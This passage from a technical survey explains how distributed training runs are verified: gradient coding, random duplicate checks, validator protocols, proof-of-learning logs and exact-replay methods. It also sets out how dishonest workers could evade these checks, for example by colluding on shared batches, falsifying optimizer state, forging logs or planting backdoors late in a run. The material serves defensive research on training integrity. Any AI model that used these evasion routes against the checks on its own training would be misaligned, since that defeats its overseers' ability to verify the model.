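- B sends g₃ − g₂ = −0.4
- C sends −g₁ − 2g₃ = −5.6

Any two reports give the sum of the three gradients. A + B is 6.0, and so are −(B + C) and (A − C)/2. If C computes its report as if the third gradient were 1.5, it sends −5.0, and the three calculations yield 6.0, 5.4 and 5.7. The mismatch shows that a worker sent a false report, but not which one. The coordinator then gives each batch to the one worker that hasn't computed it, and a majority vote identifies C.

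In the randomised version, the coordinator runs this check in only a random share φ of steps and trains normally in the rest. If a worker tampers with probability p in each step, the chance that it is still unidentified after t steps is at most (1 − φp)^t. At φ = 5% and p = 1%, the coordinator needs about 6,000 steps to identify the worker with 95% probability, and by then the worker will have tampered about 60 times.

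Gupta and Vaidya measure cost as efficiency, the number of gradients used divided by the number computed. They put the expected efficiency at no less than

1 − φ · 2f/(2f + 1)

For f = 5 and φ = 5%, this is 95.5%, but the formula averages the efficiency of individual steps, which understates the extra computation. Of 100 steps, 95 need one copy and five need at least six, so the workers do the work of at least 125 steps. Even when nobody cheats, the extra computation is φf, or 25%. In a run with 100 suspected attackers, checking 5% of steps would add five times the computation of the run itself.

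Two features of the scheme may favour an attacker who strikes late in training. Gupta and Vaidya do not require the coordinator to undo bad steps that go undetected, because the training method they analyse converges to a minimum from any starting point once the bad workers are gone. But a real run stops on schedule, so a backdoor planted shortly before the end may survive. They also suggest checking more often while the loss is high. Since loss usually falls during training, this would leave the fewest checks for the end of the run, when a saboteur has most reason to strike. The paper contains no experiments that could show how much either point matters.

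The paper also mentions that the coordinator can check a gradient by recomputing it itself. Because the coordinator's copy is trusted, one copy is enough, which reduces the extra computation from φf to φ.

### Settling a dispute with very little work

A coordinator with little computing power can still settle disputes if the workers help narrow them down. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a game in which players make claims about numbers in sealed envelopes, some players lie, and the opponent tries to learn the sum by opening as few envelopes as possible.

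In training, the numbers are the gradients of single examples. Suppose two workers report different sums over a batch of 1,024 examples. The coordinator requests both workers' sums over the first half. If these differ, it continues in that half. If they match, the sums over the second half must differ, so it continues there. After ten halvings, a single example is left, and the coordinator computes its gradient to find which worker reported a wrong value. The arithmetic has to be exact, so Hofmeister and colleagues assume that gradients take values from a finite set and that honest workers get the same result for every sum.

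With this method, f + 1 copies are enough to recover the correct gradient if the coordinator can compute up to f single-example gradients per step. DRACO's higher minimum still applies if the coordinator computes none. Adding copies can reduce the coordinator's work. With f + u copies, it computes at most f/u gradients, rounded down. To withstand four bad workers, it can use five copies and compute up to four gradients, six copies and up to two gradients, eight copies and up to one, or nine copies and none.

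Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations*, consider tasks where every individual result must be right, not just the sum. Their coordinator computes some tasks itself, but it can also exclude a group of workers without computing anything if believing them would imply that more than f others are lying, because that group must then be lying. When there are as many tasks as workers, the assignment is cyclic, and each task goes to five workers, the coordinator needs three computations instead of four to handle four bad workers. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) combines cyclic coding with compressed messages. It argues for redundancy over robust averages, which take less computation, on the ground that coding can remove the influence of Byzantine workers completely.

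In Verde, a system designed by Arun and colleagues, a referee narrows a dispute over an entire training run down to a single step. If the final hashes of two providers differ, each provider sends hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree, and both providers rerun the stretch before it with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until they isolate the step. With 20 checkpoints per round, the reruns amount to less than 6% of the original training. For a language model with eight billion parameters, the checkpoints of the weights alone take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints per round, the reruns shrink to about 1%, but storage grows to a few terabytes.

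The providers then send hashes for every operation within the disputed step. The referee finds the first operation with the same inputs but different outputs and recomputes it, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee will reach the right verdict if at least one provider is honest. If both are dishonest, it accepts a false result, and no dispute arises if they submit the same one. Resolving a dispute takes little compute, but doing the complete run twice adds at least 100%, plus the slowdown from software that makes the results match exactly.

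### When the second worker is in on it

The bound of f + 1 copies protects against the worst possible assignment, in which every colluder gets the same batch. With random assignment, this is unlikely. Suppose a share a of the workers collude, and the coordinator gives a random share φ of worker-steps to a second, randomly chosen worker. A colluding partner simply confirms the false gradient. The coordinator therefore catches a tampered unit only if it duplicates the unit and the partner is honest, which has a probability of about

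φ(1 − a)

This takes the place of φ in the usual detection formula. At φ = 5%, the coordinator has a 95% chance of catching a worker who tampers with 59 units if nobody colludes. For the same chance of detection, the worker would have to tamper with 66 units if a tenth of the workers collude, and 119 if half do. So even collusion by half the workers only about doubles the amount of tampering that a worker can expect to get away with.

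Choosing partners at random also takes far less computation than guaranteeing detection. In a run with 1,000 workers, 100 of them colluding, certain detection takes 101 copies of each gradient. Three copies with random workers catch a single tampered gradient with 99% probability, because it goes undetected only if both partners are also colluders.

Collusion does more harm when the coordinator has to assign blame. Suppose a liar and an honest partner disagree, and the coordinator asks a third worker chosen at random. With probability a, that worker is a colluder who backs the liar, and the honest partner loses the vote. If the coordinator then removes the honest partner, the colluders' share of the workforce grows. The coordinator should therefore send disputes to someone it trusts, or to enough workers that colluders can't form a majority.

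### Why duplicated batches must look like any other

A worker that can tell which of its batches have a second copy can cheat on the others as safely as if it had known the random selection in advance. A special label, an unusual batch size or a batch arriving out of order would be enough to reveal which batches are duplicated.

Colluders can also tell each other which batches they have. If two of them have the same batch, they can both report the same false gradient with no risk, because no honest worker has the duplicate. This happens in a share φa² of all worker-steps. In a run of one million worker-steps with φ = 5% and a = 10%, the colluders would find about 500 such opportunities. The formula φ(1 − a) doesn't apply to attackers who tamper only in these cases, because it assumes that they don't know who their partner is.

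The remedy, as with any random check, is to choose the partner only after the first worker has committed to its gradient. The partner will probably realise that it is doing a check, but by then the first worker can no longer react. A lazy partner that can see the committed hash could still copy it or report a match without computing anything. To prevent copying, the partner should return its own hash before it sees the first worker's.

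### Workers that police one another

Gorbunov and colleagues built their protocol for pooled computers on late selection. It assumes that more than half of the workers are honest and that everyone can read the training data. One step runs as follows:

1. Each worker computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed determines. It cuts the gradient into as many parts as there are workers and broadcasts a hash of each part. Every worker then collects one part from all the others, clips the outliers and combines the rest.
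2. The workers draw a random number together. Each one chooses a random string and publishes its hash. Once all hashes are out, the workers reveal their strings and combine them into a single number. They ban anyone who drops out or reveals a string that doesn't match, and then repeat the draw, so nobody can keep redrawing until the result suits them.
3. The random number selects m validators and gives each of them one target. A validator skips its own gradient in the next step and recomputes its target's gradient from the same weights and seed. It compares the result with the published hashes and also checks the figures that the target reported about the combining stage.
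4. If something doesn't match, the validator accuses the target, and all other workers repeat the computation. If the accusation is true, they ban the target and anyone who vouched for its false figures. If it is false, they ban the accuser.

In the last stage, each honest worker can decide from its own computation and the public hashes, so the workers don't vote. A false accusation wastes one gradient computation per worker, but the attackers lose a member.

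Some offences leave no public evidence, such as failing to send data to one particular worker. In these cases, any worker can have another removed without proof but must leave too, so an attacker can remove at most one honest worker. If seven of 16 workers are malicious and one of them removes an honest worker this way, six of the remaining 14 are malicious, and the malicious share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

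A dishonest validator who approves everything faces no penalty. With 16 workers, seven of them malicious, and one validator per step, a given false gradient has a 1 in 16 chance of being checked. The validator checking it has a 9 in 15 chance of being honest, so the chance of detection is 3.75%. If all seven attack in every step, the honest workers catch one of them in about 26% of steps, and removing all seven should take 37 steps on average.

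Gorbunov and colleagues tested this case by training ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then tampered in every step. Some reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 1,000, some computed them from wrong labels, and some sent gradients that were 1,000 steps old. With strong clipping, one validator was enough against every attack except "a little is enough", which required two. The honest workers usually banned all attackers within 150 steps, and the model recovered its earlier accuracy. Most of the rival defences, which relied on robust averaging alone, failed against most attacks. When the attackers tampered only in every tenth step, they stayed in the run longer but did less damage, and one validator was enough.

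Clipping had a small price: without any attack, the strongly clipped model ended up 0.6% less accurate than one trained normally.

In the larger test, 16 machines with identical GPUs trained ALBERT-large, a language model. Seven machines were malicious and there was one validator. The attacks raised the loss, in some cases considerably, but the model returned to its earlier level much faster than a new training run would have reached it. In a further test with 64 machines, 31 attackers and four validators, the honest machines banned all the attackers within 100–150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues ran each of two attacks only once at this size. They did not test "a little is enough", the attack that was hardest to stop on the small model, on the language model because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication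 in every step.

All these experiments measure damage by accuracy or loss. The protocol relies on later training to repair the damage rather than rolling back the steps that the attackers spoiled. This evidently works for crude sabotage, but a backdoor needn't affect the loss on ordinary text, and nobody looked for one in the recovered models.

The protocol takes less computation than full duplication. Two validators among 16 workers use an eighth of the computing power, leaving 14 workers to produce gradients, so the same amount of training takes about 14% more computation. One validator among 16, or four among 64, adds about 7%. In the ALBERT runs, a step took 28.6 seconds on average. Clipping took less than 4% of that time, even during an attack and on an ordinary processor, and the random draw ran in the background.

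All of this works only if attackers remain a minority, but in an open project one person can register under many names. Gorbunov and colleagues put newcomers on probation. The other workers ignore a newcomer's gradients until randomly chosen validators have approved T of them, and they ban the newcomer after a single false or missing one. Someone who splits one GPU evenly between two identities can do only half of the work for each. With T = 10, each identity then has about a one in a thousand chance of passing probation, so running one identity honestly is better. A banned attacker can return under a new name but must pass probation again. With 16 workers and two validators, this would take about 80 steps of honest work if all validators were honest, and longer if some were not.

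## How does proof-of-learning log a run so that parts of it can be replayed?

Gorbunov and colleagues' validators recompute a gradient one step after the original, while every worker still has the weights used to compute it. A verifier who arrives after the run has ended needs a log that lets them restart training partway through and reach the same weights as the original run.

### What a replay needs

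If the optimizer uses momentum, the log has to include the optimizer's running value as well as the weights. Suppose the toy weight is again 5.0, with a gradient of 2.0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and the optimizer multiplies its running value by 0.9 in each step before adding the new gradient. If the running value is 1.0, it becomes 2.9, and the weight moves to 5.0 − 0.1 × 2.9 = 4.71. A verifier who has only the weight has to start the running value from zero and gets 4.80, so an honest worker appears to have cheated.

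A run that restarts after a crash can tolerate this loss. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) describes an image classifier whose training stopped often and lost its momentum each time. The classifier reached 85.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 86.1%, a difference about as large as the noise between runs. But similar accuracy isn't enough for a verifier, which needs to reproduce the same weights.

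*ReplayAudit* therefore saves everything that affects the next step. A complete log contains:

| Logged item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights at the start of the stretch | The verifier has to train from the very beginning |
| Optimizer state, such as Adam's two running averages and step counter | The updates have the wrong size and direction |
| Random-number state | Dropout, which switches off random neurons in each step, picks different ones |
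| Batch indices or position in the data | The gradients come from the wrong examples |
| Hashes of the data | The trainer can present different examples when the verifier asks for them |
| Hyperparameters, including the position in the learning-rate schedule | The steps have the wrong length |
| Weights at the end of the stretch | The verifier has nothing to compare the result with |

The position in the data is hard to save in large systems, because separate machines read the data ahead of the training and some batches are still in queues when the checkpoint is due. After a restart, it may be unclear which examples the model has already seen. *Check-N-Run* (2020), a checkpointing system for recommendation models, sets exactly how many batches the readers deliver before each checkpoint, so the queues are empty when it saves. *Zephon* (2026) stores the positions of all data streams together,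 because a run that resumes on a different number of GPUs has to divide the streams differently. When the run resumes, it reprocesses the data that was in the queues and drops the records that had already reached the model. A verifier with fewer machines than the trainer would need a similar method.

The log must also be hard to falsify. *ReplayAudit* ran tests that left out one hash at a time and found that each omission let the trainer cheat in a different way. Without a hash of the job's specification, the trainer could secretly use another base model. Without a hash of the batch, it could train on unapproved data, and without a hash of the checkpoint, it could forge the last block's checkpoint.

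A less obvious way to cheat is to falsify the optimizer state. If a worker in the momentum example logs a running value of 4.0 instead of 1.0, the weight moves to 4.44, and a replay from the logged state reproduces that result. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) lists swapping the optimizer state as one of the three ways to sneak in an invalid update. Its records contain fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state before and after each step, and the state after one step must match the state before the next. Su and colleagues link their intervals in the same way, but they exclude attacks on the optimizer state from their security claims.

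### A hash tree over checkpoints

In 2020, Berghoff proposed committing to such a log with a hash tree. The tree covers the network's structure, the training method with its random seeds and hyperparameters, and a numbered list of hashes of all training examples. For each checkpoint, it also covers the number of steps so far, the weights, any optimizer or random-number state, and the indices of the examples used between that checkpoint and the next. The trainer signs the root hash.

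The verifier chooses some transitions between neighbouring checkpoints. For each one, it confirms that the entries belong under the signed root and that the examples match their hashes. It then reruns the steps and checks that they lead to the next checkpoint. The trainer has to disclose only the examples used in the chosen transitions, because the hashes reveal nothing about the others.

In Berghoff's example, the verifier checks 50 of 2,500 transitions and the attacker has tampered with five, so the attacker escapes detection 90% of the time. He also points out that one tampered transition can contain far more training than the attacker logged. The attacker could log an ordinary number of steps but run many more on poisoned data, and only a replay of that transition would reveal it.

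The verifier could first check transitions in which the weights or the performance changed unusually much. But the attacker could spread the change over the following checkpoints until none of them stands out. This would falsify those transitions too, so a random check would be more likely to select a false one.

Berghoff reports no experiments and assumes that a replay exactly reproduces the original result. The assumption matters because even a tiny rounding difference changes a hash completely.

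### The proof-of-learning log

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for replays that match only approximately. Their log has four parts:

- **W**, the weights after every s-th step
- **I**, the indices of the examples in each batch
- **H**, the hashes of those examples
- **A**, auxiliary information such as the hyperparameters, the architecture, the optimizer and the loss function

The trainer starts from random weights or an existing model and trains for E epochs of B steps each. After every step, it adds the batch indices, the data hashes and the current settings to the log. It adds the weights only after every s-th step and leaves the weights entry blank for the other steps. At the end, it encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that nobody else can copy it, and signs the result. A public timestamp shows who had the log first.

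Logging a run doesn't change the training. The published algorithm saves only the weights at each checkpoint, which is enough for plain gradient descent, but a run with momentum or Adam would need the optimizer state as well. If the data is private, the trainer can hold it back until the verifier asks for it. The data hashes in the log then prevent the trainer from inventing a dataset that fits a false log.

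Verification takes four steps:

1. The verifier checks the signature, decrypts the log and tests the starting weights.
2. For each epoch, it measures the distance between every two neighbouring checkpoints and sorts the intervals by that distance.
3. For the Q intervals with the largest distances, it compares the data with the hashes, loads the weights from the start of the interval and reruns the s steps.
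4. It measures how far the result lies from the next logged checkpoint. If this distance exceeds the tolerance δ in any interval, it rejects the whole log.

The test in the first step is meant to stop a thief from taking a finished model, training it for a few more steps and claiming that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. Random starting weights come from a known distribution, so the verifier uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how far the weights in each layer depart from the claimed distribution. It rejects the log if, in any layer, weights drawn from that distribution would depart that far less than 1% of the time. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, one network failed this test after seven training steps on average and another after a single step, when both were still barely better than guessing.

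The test can also reject honest trainers. In a network with 20 independently drawn layers, at least one layer would fail by chance in 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of honest runs. To keep this rate at 1%, the verifier would have to lower the limit for each layer from 1% to about 0.05%. Jia and colleagues recommend this kind of correction only for layers that are not drawn independently, but it is just as necessary for independent layers.

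A trainer who starts from an existing model has to supply that model's log too, and perhaps the log of the model before it. Small error rates then add up. If an honest log passes 99% of the time, a chain of five honest logs passes about 95% of the time.

### Why check the largest updates?

Updates in honest training are usually small, because a large step would overshoot the minimum. A forger who has the final weights but not their history must connect an invented history to those weights, and Jia and colleagues expected this to produce an unusually large update somewhere in the log.

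The proof-of-learning paper tested this with a forged log. A finished network was trained for one more epoch, a second network was trained from scratch for a while, and the two logs were joined. Every step in the combined log was genuine except the jump from the second network to the first. That jump was much larger than any honest update, and about as large as the distance between two independently trained models, so checking the largest update in each epoch would find it. In a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, checking 200 random steps instead would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

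The rule is much less effective against a saboteur. The size of each update is in the trainer's own log, so the trainer knows before committing which intervals the verifier will check and can tamper with the others. A worker who reports a gradient of 1.5 instead of 1.8 also makes the update smaller, so the verifier is less likely to check it. Jia and colleagues concede that a trainer who knows Q can hide a jump by taking Q legitimate but very large steps in every epoch. They suggest a larger Q, additional random checks or regular tests of the model's accuracy. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes the selection of updates as a heuristic that sacrifices accuracy to save computation.

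*ReplayAudit* ranks steps by how unusual their loss change and update size are. It takes 80% of its checks from the top 15% and draws the rest at random from the remaining steps. The evaluation used 200-step fine-tuning runs of a seven-billion-parameter language model, each with five tampered steps. The top 15% contained nine of the 15 tampered steps in three runs where the tampering quadrupled the learning rate, but only one of 15 in three runs where it skipped updates.

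Uniform sampling needed 74 checks for a 90% chance of drawing at least one tampered step. The ranking reduced this to 19 for the quadrupled learning rate, but for skipped updates it needed 92 checks in two runs and 33 in the third. The number also rose to 92 if the trainer smoothed the reported figures for the tampered steps. A ranking therefore reduces the number of checks only if it places tampered steps near the top, and the verifier doesn't know beforehand what kind of tampering to expect.

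### How closely does a replay match the original?

Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers for 200 epochs: ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. To measure the reproduction error, they took the distance between the replayed and the logged weights and divided it by the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. An error of 0 means a perfect match, while 1 means that the replay is as far from the original as an unrelated model. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

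| Distance measure | Replay of one step | Replay of the whole run | Whole run with deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| Largest single difference | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| Difference in direction (1 − cosine similarity) | 0.000 | 0.914 | 0.460 |

A replay of the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches, ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. The hardware and software add a little random noise in each step, and the next step starts from the altered weights. Jia and colleagues prove that if the noise in each step is independent and follows the same distribution, the entropy of the run, a measure of how many paths it could have taken, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The verifier therefore has to return to logged weights regularly,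 before the errors build up.

The error grew with the interval between checkpoints, but it stayed well below 1 for both networks even with only one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps. For ResNet-20, it was also lower than the error from replaying the whole run with deterministic operations enabled, which removes some sources of randomness. Enabling them slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and did not reduce the error for ResNet-50. The learning rate made little difference unless it was as high as 1, at which point training became unstable.

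The verifier sets the tolerance δ above the largest honest error and well below the distance between unrelated models. The right value depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the interval length, so the verifier has to calibrate it before checking. As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few training updates.

### Could a forger run the training backwards?

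A forger who has only the final weights could try to calculate a history from them. For each step back, the forger must find earlier weights W_{t−1} that satisfy

W_{t−1} − η · ∇L(W_{t−1}) = W_t

To undo a training step, a forger needs the gradient at the earlier weights, which are still unknown. Suppose the toy model's gradient is always 0.4 times its weight, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moved the weight from 5.0 to 4.8. The forger knows only the final weight, 4.8. The gradient there is 1.92, so the first guess at the earlier weight is 4.8 + 0.1 × 1.92 = 4.992. The gradient at 4.992 is 1.9968, which makes the second guess 4.9997. Each guess takes one gradient computation, about as much work as a training step, so reconstructing a whole run backwards should take at least as much work as training.

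The forger could try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps back. Jia and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, by going back 50 steps. At learning rates above 0.0001, the error grew quickly after a few steps. Going back also took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training. For the two ResNets, the reconstructed steps had errors of 0.048 and 0.016 in Euclidean distance, compared with 0.001 for honest steps on CIFAR-10. When they trained the ResNets for 50 steps and then went back 50, the resulting weights failed the test for random starting weights.

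Jia and colleagues present their claim about how much computation inversion takes as a conjecture, because they know of no way to prove it. The conjecture covers only forgers who solve the equation numerically for exactly the same model, not those who avoid inversion, and the experiments covered only 50 steps of fairly small networks. A false log needs to satisfy the equation only within the tolerance, and only in the intervals that the verifier checks. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* exploited this to construct logs that passed with less work than honest training.

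### How much computation and storage does it take?

The verifier replays Q intervals of s steps in each of E epochs, while the original run had E · B steps. This gives

steps to replay = E · Q · s

share of the training repeated = Q · s / B

storage = (E · B / s) · size of one checkpoint

With 390 steps per epoch, a checkpoint every 13 steps and Q = 1, the verifier repeats 3.3% of the training, and the trainer stores 6,000 checkpoints over 200 epochs. With one checkpoint per epoch, the trainer stores only 200, which many trainers would save anyway. But each epoch is then a single interval, so even with Q = 1 the verifier must repeat the whole run unless it skips some epochs. Checking Q intervals per epoch also works poorly for a run that goes through its data only once, because the verifier would check only Q intervals in total.

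Repeated epochs also increase the share of the dataset that the trainer must disclose, because each epoch uses the examples in a new order. Jia and colleagues estimate that the verifier will need a share of 1 − (1 − Qs/B)^E. In the example with 13-step intervals, the verifier repeats only 3.3% of the training but needs 99.9% of the dataset. In a run with a single epoch, both shares would be 3.3%.

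Language model checkpoints take up far more space. Suppose a model has 1.6 billion parameters and trains with Adam for 100,000 steps. Each checkpoint stores the weights and Adam's two running averages for each weight, all at 4 bytes per value. That comes to 12 bytes per parameter, or 19.2 gigabytes per checkpoint.

| | Checkpoint every 100 steps | Checkpoint every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checkpoints | 1,000 | 100 |
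| Storage with Adam's state (12 bytes per parameter) | 19.2 TB | 1.92 TB |
| Storage for weights only (2 bytes per parameter) | 3.2 TB | 0.32 TB |
| Intervals replayed at φ = 5% | 50 | 5 |
| Steps replayed at φ = 5% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The longer interval needs a tenth of the storage for the same amount of replay, but rounding errors build up over ten times as many steps. The 2-byte row follows Jia and colleagues, who halved the storage by saving weights at lower precision and found that this added very little error. That row applies only to optimizers that keep no running values.

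The hashes can take up noticeable space too. Berghoff suggests a tree with 16 branches at each node, with one 32-byte hash for every 16 weights. For a network with 134 million weights, the tree adds about 270 megabytes to a 512-megabyte checkpoint. Hashing larger blocks would avoid most of this and have no drawback, since the verifier loads the complete checkpoint anyway.

Large training runs already write checkpoints often. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), the GPUs usually save their state every 100 steps. All copies of the model have the same weights and optimizer state, so only one copy has to write them. Each GPU has a different position in the data, but these positions are small enough to save after every step. Crash recovery needs only the latest checkpoint, while an audit needs every checkpoint until the verifier has drawn the intervals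 to replay, so auditing mainly adds storage. *ReplayAudit* writes checkpoints in the background, which cut the pause for each one from 184 to 5.5 milliseconds, although it saves only the small add-on modules that it trains.

Fine-tuning of this kind needs much less storage because most of the model never changes. In one test, Su and colleagues train about 25 million of a model's four billion parameters. At 12 bytes per trained parameter, each checkpoint takes up 0.3 gigabytes, so a million-step run that saves one every 2,000 steps would need about 150 gigabytes.

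Other designs delete checkpoints sooner. Nguyen and colleagues delete them after every epoch, but this lets the trainer learn how many checks are left. Liu and Sharma decide during training whether to replay a step, and free the memory if they don't need it. This made training a two-billion-parameter model up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. But the checking program runs on the trainer's own machine, and its practical version is secure only if the trainer cannot alter or imitate it.

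Storing a hash of each interval's final weights instead of the weights themselves would also save space, but Jia and colleagues decided against it because rounding differences would make honest replays fail. Nguyen and colleagues use hashes only to make later changes to the record detectable, and they check a chosen segment by comparing the actual weights.

### What changes when the prover is a worker?

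Jia and colleagues intended proof-of-learning both for settling who owns a model and for checking workers that train one for somebody else. All their experiments concern single models, and much of the design serves to prove ownership. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that the proof of ownership depends on a training record that only the original trainer would know. The judge has no record of their own, and the thief has to invent a complete history that leads to the stolen weights.

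A coordinator already knows most of what a judge would have to find out. In a scheme like Su and colleagues', where the owner publishes the whole plan in advance, the worker only has to supply the checkpoints. The coordinator can check the starting weights by direct comparison instead of a statistical test. The worker can't choose convenient batches, invent data afterwards or use huge steps to hide a jump in the weights, because any departure from the published plan counts as an error that a replay can expose.

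A dishonest worker has a much easier task than a thief. It has done nearly all of the training and has a genuine log, so it needs to falsify only a small part. The argument about how much computation inversion takes doesn't help here. Jia and colleagues define a dishonest spoof as one that takes less computation than honest training, which describes a lazy worker but not necessarily a saboteur, who may be willing to do all of the work and more. The coordinator should choose the intervals to replay at random instead of by size.

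Jia and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a worker trains alone for several steps before sending its weights to the coordinator. This makes the worker's log easy to replay, because the coordinator knows the weights and batches it handed out and can repeat those steps and compare the result.

If the workers average their gradients at every step, the weights depend on every worker's gradients. Replaying 100 steps of a run with 1,000 workers means recomputing 100,000 gradients, and a mismatch shows only that at least one worker was wrong. To find out which workers were wrong, the coordinator also needs a hash of every worker's gradient in each step, or the gradient itself if replays don't reproduce gradients exactly.

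Checking a single worker-step takes one gradient computation, but the verifier needs the weights from exactly that step. If the last checkpoint is 99 steps old, the verifier can recover the weights by applying the 99 averaged gradients in order, provided someone has stored them. For the model with 1.6 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number, each averaged gradient takes up 3.2 gigabytes. Storing all of them would take 320 terabytes over the whole run, compared with 19.2 terabytes for a checkpoint every 100 steps. A coordinator that chooses which steps to check during training can avoid this by saving the weights for only those steps.

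## Can a replay be made to match the original exactly?

The replays that Jia and colleagues measured came close to the original weights but did not match them, so their verifier must accept differences within a tolerance. If replays matched exactly, the verifier could compare hashes instead.

### Where the differences come from

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding 10⁻⁶ to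 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives zero, while subtracting 10⁸ from itself before adding 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶.

Training consists largely of long sums. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of threads, and GPUs with different numbers of cores split it differently. Even a single GPU can add in a different order each time if every thread adds its share as soon as it finishes. Qiang and colleagues repeated a gradient computation ten times for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The largest difference in any gradient entry averaged 0.00049.

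Different kinds of hardware also give different results for some operations. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, had to remove several such differences so that outsiders could replay their language model's training on their own computers. One difference arises when multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Some machine code rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, while a fused instruction rounds only once, at the end. With rounding to three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0 in two steps, because 1.5129 is first rounded to 1.51. The fused instruction gives 0.0029.

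Numbers very close to zero cause another difference. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. Division by a whole number can also give a different last digit, because an ordinary processor performs the division while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal.

Random numbers can differ much more, because each platform has its own generator. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, gave five types of NVIDIA GPU the same seed, and all five produced identical lists of up to 40,960 random numbers. At 40,961 numbers, the oldest GPU produced a different list, and at 69,633 a second type did too. Two machines with the same seed could therefore switch off different neurons during dropout. Srivastava and colleagues avoided this by assembling long lists from shorter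 ones.

### The same machine or any machine

Determinism means a computation gives identical bits every time on the same kind of machine with the same software. Bitwise reproducibility means it gives identical bits on different kinds of hardware. Gensyn, which builds tools for verifying AI computations, offers both as separate modes in its software for running finished models. The deterministic mode uses PyTorch's built-in settings, while the reproducible mode replaces the underlying operations with Gensyn's own.

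Using built-in settings (the same seed, software version and deterministic operations), Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a training run exactly on one type of GPU but got different weights on another type. The weights ended an average distance of 1.1 apart, compared with 133.2 for runs that processed the data in different orders, but any difference, however small, changes the hash.

A verifier with the same type of chip as the worker therefore needs only determinism, but one with different hardware needs reproducibility, which researchers have achieved in two ways.

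### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues use rounding to remove most of the small differences between the two machines' calculations. The trainer computes each layer of the network with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result to 32 bits. This works because differences between GPUs begin in the last digits.

Rounding fails to make the two results match when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose the trainer and the auditor, who repeats the training on another GPU, both round to two decimals. The trainer gets 1.80499 and rounds it to 1.80, while the auditor gets 1.80501 and rounds it to 1.81. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor then rounds down as well.

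Following the trainer's logged rounding direction would sometimes cause a mismatch. If the trainer gets 1.79999, it rounds up to 1.80. An auditor who gets 1.80001 should round down to reach the same number, but following the trainer's "up" would give 1.81. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" whenever a value is very close to its rounded result. The threshold depends on the operation, because some operations' results differ more between GPUs than others.

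Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly throughout training for every pairing of trainer and auditor.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Learning to classify CIFAR-10 images | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
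| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time per step for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Corrections by the auditor per step | about 25 | about 21 |

The trainer took 17–38% longer and the auditor 29–69% longer than without rounding and logging. These figures may leave out some of the slowdown from using 64-bit numbers. Because the auditor repeats the whole run, training and audit together took 2.5 to 3.1 times as long as training alone. A verifier could use the same logs to replay only some intervals, but the trainer would then have to keep full checkpoints as well as hashes.

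Storage is the bigger problem. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving GPT-2's weights after every step would take 2.78 gigabytes each time, more than 140 times as much as their log. That advantage disappears if proof-of-learning saves a checkpoint only about every 140 steps. The log also grows with the amount of training data. Each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so the log took up about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run on 400 billion tokens would produce about 16 petabytes, and a larger model would produce more per token.

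Fewer than one in ten million logged decisions led the auditor to make a correction. Rounding more coarsely, to 27 bits, removed the need for corrections in both tasks. But nobody can yet predict which decisions the auditor will need, so the trainer has to log them all.

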